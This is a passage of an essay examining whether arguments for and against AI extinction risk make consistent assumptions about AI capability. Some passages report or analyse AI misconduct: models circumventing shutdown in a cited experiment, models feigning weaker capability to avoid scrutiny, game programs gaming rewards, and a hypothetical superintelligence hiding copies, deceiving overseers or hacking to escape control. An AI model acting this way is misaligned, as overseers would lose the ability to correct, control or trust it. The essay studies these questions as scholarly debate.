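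Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, argued more broadly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call one mind simply smarter than another. He also disputed the hope that a superintelligence would quickly solve humanity's problems, arguing that thinking alone can't cure diseases or produce fusion power because scientists have to run experiments, which take time. Elsewhere he was very optimistic about adding AI to existing products, but that requires many specialised systems and no superhuman mind.

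### Can AI be useless and still do great harm?

Some critics seem to have the opposite problem from Andreessen's. They call AI useless, then warn that it will destroy jobs or democracy. They contradict themselves only if the harm requires AI to work well.

AI often doesn't need to be capable to cause harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Both systems worked badly, and the danger came from people trusting them anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence*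 (2019), Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who makes a similar point: the real problem with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

People can also lose their jobs to bad AI. Suppose that for every 100 calls to a helpline, human staff solve 90 problems for $500, while a chatbot solves 60 for $50. Replacing the staff leaves 30 more problems unsolved but saves $450. The company profits if each of those failures costs it less than $15, even if they cost the callers far more. A critic can therefore consistently say that the chatbot is worse than the staff and will replace them.

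A critic would contradict herself if she said both that AI can't do most jobs even tolerably and that society will soon not need workers. If AI can't do the work, employers who need it done will have to hire people again. Bender and Hanna avoid this contradiction because they mostly expect AI to make jobs worse, with employers using it as an excuse to cut staff and pay.

Critics who warn about AI's effect on democracy contradict themselves if they say that chatbots write only worthless text but will win elections by changing voters' minds, because changing minds takes skill. They can consistently fear that chatbots will produce enough text to bury reliable news, since the quality of each article would hardly matter. That fear still needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists election manipulation among the widely predicted harms that had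 not materialised by September 2025.

A critic who expects bad AI to do lasting harm must also explain why its users won't abandon it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to make business sense. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise. But they admit that market pressure has worked badly in social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Bad AI is likely to last longest where the people it harms can't tell what hurt them or don't buy it themselves, as when a hospital chooses the software used on its patients.

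### Which assumptions have the results of 2026 overtaken?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The community that maintains Lean has verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

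The title of Aaronson's post is a joke about a 2021 paper Bender co-wrote, which described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The proof refutes the conclusion some people drew from this, that such models could only rearrange what others had written and could never discover anything. It does not refute the paper's claim about meaning, since a system might produce a valid proof without understanding it. But if that is possible, the claim about meaning gives little reassurance about what AI can do.

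Given these results, Ng's rule of thumb also no longer describes AI's limits, because nobody can prove the Riemann hypothesis with a second of thought. Ng offered the rule in 2016 as a guide to the near future, so he was not necessarily wrong, but anyone who still uses it to dismiss AI risk is relying on an outdated rule.

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, now looks wrong as a prediction that progress would stall. But part of his argument was that neural networks need help from systems that follow explicit rules, and a model that checks its proofs with Lean gets that kind of help. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new mathematical results OpenAI had released in October could be a real step towards AGI or could have no use outside fields where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had revealed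 too little for anyone to tell.

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not give up his general view of AI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months, and argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. He also doubts that the proof, which he puts at 250,000 pages, is useful or technically innovative. He is therefore as cautious about the achievement's benefits as about its risks.

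In a joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's release less than a year after the essay makes that prediction look much too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as a science. Because both sides made the same mistake, it doesn't show whether either side's assumptions are consistent.

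Their expectation has held up better outside mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers aren't. Kelly's argument still holds for a similar reason. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so a proof can't show that AI would cure diseases faster than laboratories and trials allow.

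Narayanan and Kapoor have nevertheless changed their emphasis. In 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they hardly discussed it in their original essay. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to plan regular tests for it, and said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still believe human institutions will set the pace of change.

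The remaining dispute is about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for warning of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task whose results people can test definitively, including improving AI itself. Sceptics can answer that much important work, including much of AI research, has no such test. But hacking does, so they should still expect AI to excel at it.

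## Do arguments that grant superintelligence then treat it as weak?

Some writers who doubt that superintelligence will ever exist also argue that it would be harmless if it did, because people would notice the danger and stop it. They contradict themselves if they grant that a machine could outthink everyone but assume it would overlook an obvious trick. Some versions of the argument have this fault, but others rely on physical limits, rival machines or never building the machine at all.

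### "We can switch it off"

In a passage that Russell quotes, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then people should, as a species, feel greatly humbled, so he did not offer this as a reason to stop worrying.

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had more faith that people could shut down a dangerous AI. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* reports his answer to a scenario in which computers become so smart that they want to destroy humanity. He asked whether people wouldn't notice and start turning the computers off. He then described the AI moving from computer to computer while people raced to shut down the last one. He said this was a movie, and that the current state of the Earth did not support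 any such scenario.

When Schmidt said that people would notice, he accepted the scenario but assumed that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would not hide its plans. He also rejected the scenario, at least for 2016, by saying that the world was not like this. That second reply was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't support the first, even if he meant them as independent arguments.

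Schmidt changed his view over several years of rapid progress, which is not inconsistent. In December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he said that people should seriously consider unplugging AI once it can improve itself, and must make sure that it can't counteract the attempt. Futurism reports that when the interviewer asked whether such a system could do that, he replied that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug". This doesn't answer the question, because pulling the plug helps only if someone does it in time and the AI is not also running elsewhere. Futurism also reports that in another talk he predicted that self-improving AI won't "have to listen to us anymore".

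Other people still rely on the off switch. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who argued that people can oversee, unplug or shut down AI. But one expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that people can turn off badly behaved AI.

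### "Don't build one"

In the 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and tells people not to build one. This advice doesn't require the machine to be weak, because the machine would never exist. It does assume that people would know what they were building and that everyone would refrain.

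Just before this advice, Pinker makes the riskier claim that without human cooperation, an AI that sought power "would remain an impotent brain in a vat". He thinks even a superintelligent system would need faster processors, a power supply and robotic limbs, and could get them only if its human victims worked to give it control.

Pinker never grants the kind of superintelligence that his opponents fear, so his argument is consistent even though it seems to grant superintelligence and then treat it as weak. Like Kelly, he thinks that learning about the world takes time and rejects the idea of intelligence as a single power. He describes it as a collection of gadgets for solving particular problems. He therefore responds to his opponents' fear by describing a different kind of machine.

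He would still have to explain why his machine would lack the gadget for winning people's cooperation. That was easier in 2019, before experiments in which AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did. An AI might not need to persuade anyone, since companies may connect it to factories and power grids to save money. Pinker expects a strong culture of safety to prevent this. He points out that accidental deaths at work, at home and on the roads have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and doubts that engineers would hand control of the physical world to untested machines. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, so it can't be a reason for them to stop doing so.

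### Would a superintelligence need people?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suppose that someone builds an AI "generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task". They argue that it would still need people to provide electricity, chips and network cables. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this and preserve humanity, since people would be as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to human existence.

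Their argument relies on the AI being intelligent enough not to kill the people who run its power stations. But that would not be enough to make people safe. A machine that needed people could keep them alive and working without leaving them in charge, just as farmers depend on cows and still decide how each cow lives and when it dies.

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could stop depending on people. If machines took over mining, shipping, chip-making, and the building of power plants and data centres, it might decide that people were a drain on resources. They expect automating this work to take a long time, because robotics is developing much more slowly than AI, and they expect each major step to give people a chance to intervene.

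Here they come close to forgetting that they granted superintelligence. Robotics in 2023 advanced as fast as human engineers could manage, and an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task should also be better at designing robots. Their partial defence is that software can be copied almost instantly but hardware can't, so even a perfect design would leave factories to build. That justifies expecting some delay after superintelligence arrives, but not one as long as human engineers would need.

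Richards and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that a superintelligence could trick people into building power plants or using weapons on its behalf. They propose tackling the manipulation that already exists by teaching people about AI and developing protective software, much as companies now do against phishing emails. Training that helps an office worker spot a fake invoice may do little against a machine that is better than any person at deception. They don't say that such training would be enough, and if they don't think it would be, they haven't answered the objection.

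They conclude only that extinction by AI should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they support some research into it. They also treat the remaining steps towards automation as red flags that would show the danger was growing. They can use these steps as warnings without assuming that people could stop a superintelligence that had already taken them.

### The checkpoints argument

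Swoboda and colleagues combine these replies into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control over the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
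3. At any checkpoint that people encounter, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions at these checkpoints.

They present this as a plausible reconstruction and don't attribute all of it to Pinker, Schmidt or anyone else, so a fault in the reconstruction doesn't prove that any of these people contradicted themselves.

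Even if the conclusion is true, people could waste the opportunity. Anyone who wants to show that the risk deserves little concern therefore also has to argue that people will probably act and that their action will work.

Swoboda and colleagues object that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which it would greatly exceed people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking. They argue that such a system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and break into military networks. It could prepare for a shutdown by hiding copies of itself, or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage.

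The table shows what each checkpoint would need in order to work.

| Checkpoint | What would have to be true | Does this treat superintelligence as weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | Developers recognise the danger in advance and all hold back | No, because it does not exist yet |
| Controlling its resources | It cannot buy, steal or talk its way to more | Yes, unless there are no more resources within its reach |
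| Automating the economy | Robots and factories take a long time to build | No, if the delay is physical |
| Giving it weapons | It cannot hack the controls or deceive the people who hold them | Yes, unless the controls are physically out of its reach and people refuse its requests |
| Shutting it down | People notice in time and can reach every copy | Yes, unless it does not resist or something else restrains it |

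Having several checkpoints also gives less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose each of the four later checkpoints has a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous superintelligence. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But a machine that can deceive the people guarding one checkpoint can probably deceive the people guarding the others. If the four always succeed or fail together, the chance that all four fail is 30%.

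Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, similarly compare layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese, where protection depends partly on whether the holes line up. They distinguish a ban on building extremely powerful AI from "oversight", which means reliably detecting and disabling dangerous systems after they exist. Either would save humanity, but only oversight has to work against a machine that is already very powerful.

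### Stopping before anyone builds it

Doubts about the first checkpoint mostly concern the people developing AI. Swoboda and colleagues question whether developers would recognise a dangerous system in time, because new models have shown abilities nobody predicted and tools for examining their inner workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. They also doubt that developers would cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which Marcus signed. One of the paper's authors works at the institute.

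Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a ban would require the whole world to agree, although each country would gain by carrying on. They think an accident might make agreement easier. The Hindenburg disaster, for example, ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given them up for that reason.

Even this checkpoint can depend on assuming that AI is weak. Developers need to test each system before building a stronger one, and a system might deceive its testers. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models pretended to be less capable to avoid closer scrutiny. "Don't build one" therefore works best if people stop well before the systems they test become good at deception.

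### Physical limits and rival machines

A writer can consistently say that an AI is superintelligent and that physical limits would restrain it, but has to show that those limits would hold however intelligent the AI was. A factory, for example, takes time to build no matter who designs it. A locked door is a weaker example if the AI can persuade someone to open it.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, looked for limits of this kind in 2025. One of them, Michael Vermeer, argued in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy. According to The Sociable, the conditions the researchers identified include an AI that aims to cause extinction, a robust way for it to act in the physical world, and a way for it to survive without human maintainers. High intelligence alone would not satisfy any of these conditions.

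The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI would not need to hurry. Once people had lost control, it argued, they would probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it needed to build the robots it lacked. If that is right, the physical limits affect when extinction could happen more than whether it could. RAND's case would then depend on people regaining control during the delay while a superintelligence tried to stop them.

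One optimistic argument in *Why They Disagree* is that powerful AIs with conflicting interests would keep each other from dominating humanity. This argument, too, is consistent with everything in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a superintelligence's opponents would also be superintelligent.

Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this as another way humanity might survive. They suppose there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence shares human aims. If only one exists, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If many exist, and half share human aims, the two groups might bargain and divide the world's resources about equally. Humanity would then survive with about half of them, which most people would prefer to a 50% chance of having them all.

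But the machines might fight instead of bargaining. The hostile ones might easily destroy humanity even while friendly ones opposed them, or might be more capable because their designers had sacrificed nothing for safety. The reply also assumes that someone has built friendly superintelligences. Two hostile ones could check each other's power without protecting people.

### Does the objection assume too much?

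Swoboda and colleagues are right that anyone who grants Bostrom's definition can't then assume that a superintelligence will be naive about money, persuasion or computer networks. But they sometimes overlook Narayanan and Kapoor's point that capability doesn't automatically bring power. The best chess program beats the world champion in an even game, but it would lose if it started with only a king and pawns. Likewise, a superintelligence running on one isolated computer might understand all its options and still have none that would succeed.

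A superintelligence's starting position would depend on what people had connected it to. Swoboda and colleagues describe one deeply integrated into power grids and financial networks, but no definition of intelligence implies that it would start out connected to them. This point helps the optimist only if people would isolate the machine, but companies that build one to make money will want to connect it to other systems.

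Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds people, while the one that Richards and colleagues grant only has to be generally better than people at almost any cognitive task. A machine slightly better than the best human strategist could still lose to a government with thousands of strategists and control of the electricity. So the charge that Richards and colleagues underestimate superintelligence rests partly on a stronger definition than their own. Their advice about manipulation looks inadequate under either definition.

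Very high intelligence also does not imply that a machine will resist being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument, which Russell also makes, that an AI would resist in order to achieve its goals. Thorstad points out that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. We need to know what an AI's goals are and how much weight each one has before concluding that it would resist shutdown in the course of causing a catastrophe.

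He also reviews a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain conditions an AI will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad answers that a shutdown request is evidence of danger, so it can change those expectations. Suppose an AI values finishing its work at 10 and a disaster at −1,000. If it thinks continuing carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −40, and it should prefer to stop.

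The calculation gives this result only because the AI counts a human disaster as a loss. If it didn't, the request would give it no reason to stop. Someone who grants that an AI is extremely capable can therefore use Thorstad's reply, unless they also grant that it is hostile. Anyone defending the checkpoints argument has to allow for a hostile AI, because they have accepted that a superintelligence may have goals that conflict with human values.

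Experiments on existing models do not settle how a superintelligence would behave. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

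Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour, and notes that the task involved no significant harm. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would resist being shut down. It is equally poor evidence that one would comply, since these models are more than a year old and were never close to superintelligence.

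In a 2026 review of 81 papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil write that it is still "highly contested" whether any AI could exceed human control. The length of time also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether oversight could protect humanity for thousands of years, over which small risks add up. If oversight has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over a century but about 26% over 3,000 years. It is therefore much easier to argue that people could control a superintelligence during this century than for thousands of years.

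### Two arguments that do not depend on AI's weakness

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Its defenders say that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future instead of problems such as bias and surveillance. This is a claim about people's attention, so someone can make it whether they expect AI to stall or to become superintelligent.

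Swoboda and colleagues find its claims largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment. They also point to California's governor, who signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as over which safety measures to prioritise. They give evidence that attention to current harms has held steady or grown, but this is not decisive, because attention might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

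Richards and colleagues make this argument about priorities alongside their argument about dependence. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but receives relatively little money because it is so unlikely. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very unlikely, so the argument about priorities needs support from the one about dependence.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, the danger comes from people who use ordinary AI recklessly, maliciously or without understanding it. Its defenders say that AI can threaten humanity only through such failings, which society already has good reasons to reduce. They conclude that society has little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover. They can hold this view without treating superintelligence as weak,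 because they expect serious harm to come earlier and from less capable systems.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent many serious risks, but think the conclusion goes too far. Several careful research groups might each do nothing wrong, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender could call combining them careless and count that as human frailty too. But if every disaster is blamed on human frailty, the argument can't be used to identify which failings to fix. Finding out may require studying the scenarios its defenders want to set aside.

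## Do people who warn of AI risk make inconsistent assumptions too?

Critics say that people who warn of AI risk also make inconsistent assumptions. They say the feared AI is supposed to be smart enough to conquer the world but not to understand what people wanted from it, or able to design a plague but not a vaccine. Two philosophers add that the best-known argument for extinction risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses.

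The test for warnings is the same as for dismissals, namely whether their assumptions about AI capability are consistent. A warning that passes may still depend on an unstated premise.

### Brilliant but foolish

In one cautionary tale, people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, and it gives everyone tumours so that it has more patients to experiment on. Rodney Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to do this would understand the trouble it was causing.

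Russell answers that the machine may fully understand the harm its plan would cause. If its best plan harms people, the harm must involve something they value but left out of the goal, so the machine has no reason to count it against the plan. He compares the machine to a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

Understanding a wish is a capability, while acting on it is a propensity. Russell's warning is therefore consistent, because his machine can be highly intelligent throughout and still not do what people meant. Some other versions of the story are inconsistent. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes whether a superintelligence would want to follow instructions from whether it would take them too literally. A writer who says that the AI gave people tumours because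 it misunderstood what they meant is assuming that it understands people less well than a child does, so she can't also assume that it would outwit every government.

Steven Pinker put the objection to Russell in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. Pinker called the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require idiocy from both the designers, who would have to give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure, and the system, which would have to pursue one goal regardless of every other effect. He said that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as the means to go fast. He concluded that a machine pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent".

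Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. That definition rules out a dangerous superintelligence, but not a machine that is extremely good at getting the wrong result. Russell suggested calling such a machine a "superoptimizer".

Pinker had accepted Russell's distinction earlier in the same conversation. He argued against people who expect an intelligent machine to crave power by saying that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". But if intelligence implies nothing about a machine's goals, it doesn't imply that they will be numerous or sensible. So Pinker dismissed a second fear by dropping the orthogonality thesis he had used to dismiss the first.

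He can repair his position by claiming only that engineers would never build a machine with a single goal and set it loose. But that is a prediction about engineers, and it doesn't show that the warning refutes itself. Russell had a counterexample to the prediction. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system around the world with the wrong objective. Russell asked about Facebook's practice of choosing content to get more clicks. LeCun said the company had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said it was the incorrect objective.

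Russell also argued that adding goals doesn't solve the problem, because any list will leave something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser tends to push whatever the list omits to an extreme. If its only goals are to raise a factory's output and protect the workers, it will dump all the waste in the river, even if that raises output by only 1%.

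This argument has its own unstated premise, that an AI's goals come from a list. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and Amodei reports that the models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from it. He thinks one of the most important hidden assumptions in pessimistic arguments is that an AI must pursue a single, narrow goal. He still worries about extinction, because a model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. An AI like that would understand its instructions, so Brooks's objection does not apply.

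Pinker made a better charge of inconsistency near the end of the conversation. People who warn of AI risk say the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a superintelligence might do. He argued that the same complexity would stop the superintelligence from foreseeing what people would do.

But the machine needs less foresight than the engineers do. To guarantee safety, engineers have to rule out every dangerous plan, while the machine needs only one plan that works and can change it as people respond. A chess champion can likewise win without foreseeing the whole game. Pinker's argument does refute scenarios in which the AI predicts everything, and Russell agreed that some of the feats people imagine are impossible.

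Russell also said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and expected people to restrict further development if they could not make AI safe. People can warn about a danger without predicting that it will happen.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Each premise is true in some sense, but "light" changes its meaning between them and the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find the same mistake in what they take to be the standard argument for extinction risk:

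1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They believe each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but they can't find one sense that makes both true.

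| Meaning of "intelligence" | People could not control a superintelligence | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful, because a general intelligence can reflect on its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because it cannot see beyond its task | True |

Müller and Cannon base their doubt about general intelligence on how people behave. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They see no reason why a machine far better at thinking than any human couldn't do the same.

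Müller and Cannon base their doubt about instrumental intelligence on programs that already beat everyone at chess and Go. These programs are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In the frightening scenario, a chess program realises that it would win more often if it had more electricity or if all its opponents were dead. To realise this, it has to consider the world outside the game. They ask why it would stop before considering whether winning at chess matters.

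Müller and Cannon give the example of a much more powerful successor to AlphaGo. People who warn of AI risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

They conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They also say they could well be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

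### Can one meaning support both premises?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument for AI risk. He reasons that an AI that can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations must be able to look beyond a game board and understand people, because both help it succeed. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake, but he expects it to keep that goal in nearly all cases.

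Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. If keeping its goal leads to a trillion paperclips and switching leads to a million, it will keep its goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the paperclip maker unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise to create and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, but for the sake of the paperclips.

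He similarly argues that the Go program can have the thoughts it seems to lack. It can consider whether killing everyone is bad, but it may not reach the conclusion we would like. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the program can conclude that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because reducing suffering is not its goal.

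This reply successfully answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence". In both premises, the word can mean skill at achieving goals in many situations. The argument also doesn't require an AI that is unable to reason about ethics, because an AI can think about moral questions without being motivated by the answers.

The reply does not show that the orthogonality thesis is true of the machines people will build. Häggström starts with an AI that has one fixed final goal and judges everything by it, but whether an AI will be like that is part of the dispute. He admits that this gives his argument "a bit of circularity". People often change even their deepest goals, and he suggests they do so because they are confused about what they want. But if AI systems learn their motivations from human writing, as Amodei describes, they may be confused in the same way.

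Häggström also says that most of his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He is sceptical but thinks the combination deserves some probability. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 that all three are true, and thinks the risk of extinction is zero if they are and 0.1 otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is a little lower than 0.1 but still serious.

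Even the zero is optimistic, because objective morality might not favour humanity. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that pleasure is all that matters. If this were true, a superintelligence that acted on it might turn everything, including people, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung questions whether these conditions would protect people at all. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has a reason or motive not to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. Internalism seems to imply that a superintelligence with perfect moral knowledge would have a motive to behave well.

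Dung replies that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. An internalist can accept that a psychopath might lecture brilliantly on ethics and feel no motive to act on what he says, but she will deny that he is sincerely making moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

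Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it according to a rule. Researchers can choose almost any rule, and the system can become very good at earning rewards under it. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles collecting rewards instead of playing as their designers intended. But he leaves open whether researchers could train the full range of a superintelligence's skills with almost any rule. If only some goals can produce such broad ability, the thesis could hold for game-playing programs but not for superintelligence.

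Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a thread on LessWrong. One reader objected that most people who warn of AI think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon replied that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Another reader pointed out that humans have general intelligence, yet their goals have ranged from proving Fermat's Last Theorem to exterminating whole peoples. This is good evidence against relying on reflection to make an intelligent being kind.

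### From possible to likely

A more serious limitation of the orthogonality thesis is that it is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who use the thesis defend the modest claim that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, then write as if they had shown that it probably will. To know which goals to expect, you have to know how developers train the AI.

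People who make this switch are missing a premise, but they haven't contradicted themselves. Some authors have tried to supply that premise. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder, and argues that each is insufficient, or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately arrange for it.

Others rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish that version. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets earlier criticism of this kind as showing that the thesis lacks support, not that it is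 false. Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, complains that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for definitive proof. These doubts are a bigger problem for people who are nearly certain of disaster than for someone who puts the risk at 10%, who needs only a fair chance that the thesis is true.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more strongly, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things they are connected, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect an intelligent machine to have values of some sort, but they may not be ours.

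### Strong at attack and weak at defence

The probability bound that applies to optimists also applies to people who warn of AI risk. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that AI will be able to design a pandemic virus by 2035, but only a 0.1 probability that it will be able to design a vaccine against that virus by then. She must think that if AI can design the virus, the chance that it can also design the vaccine is at most 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The two tasks share a lot of biology, so she should explain why this chance is so low.

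Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the *AI 2027* scenario makes inconsistent assumptions about AI capability. He says it gives the leading AI godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He calls this incompatible with the scenario's own forecast that, even in its pessimistic version, cures for cancer and ageing will exist by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and filters against disease.

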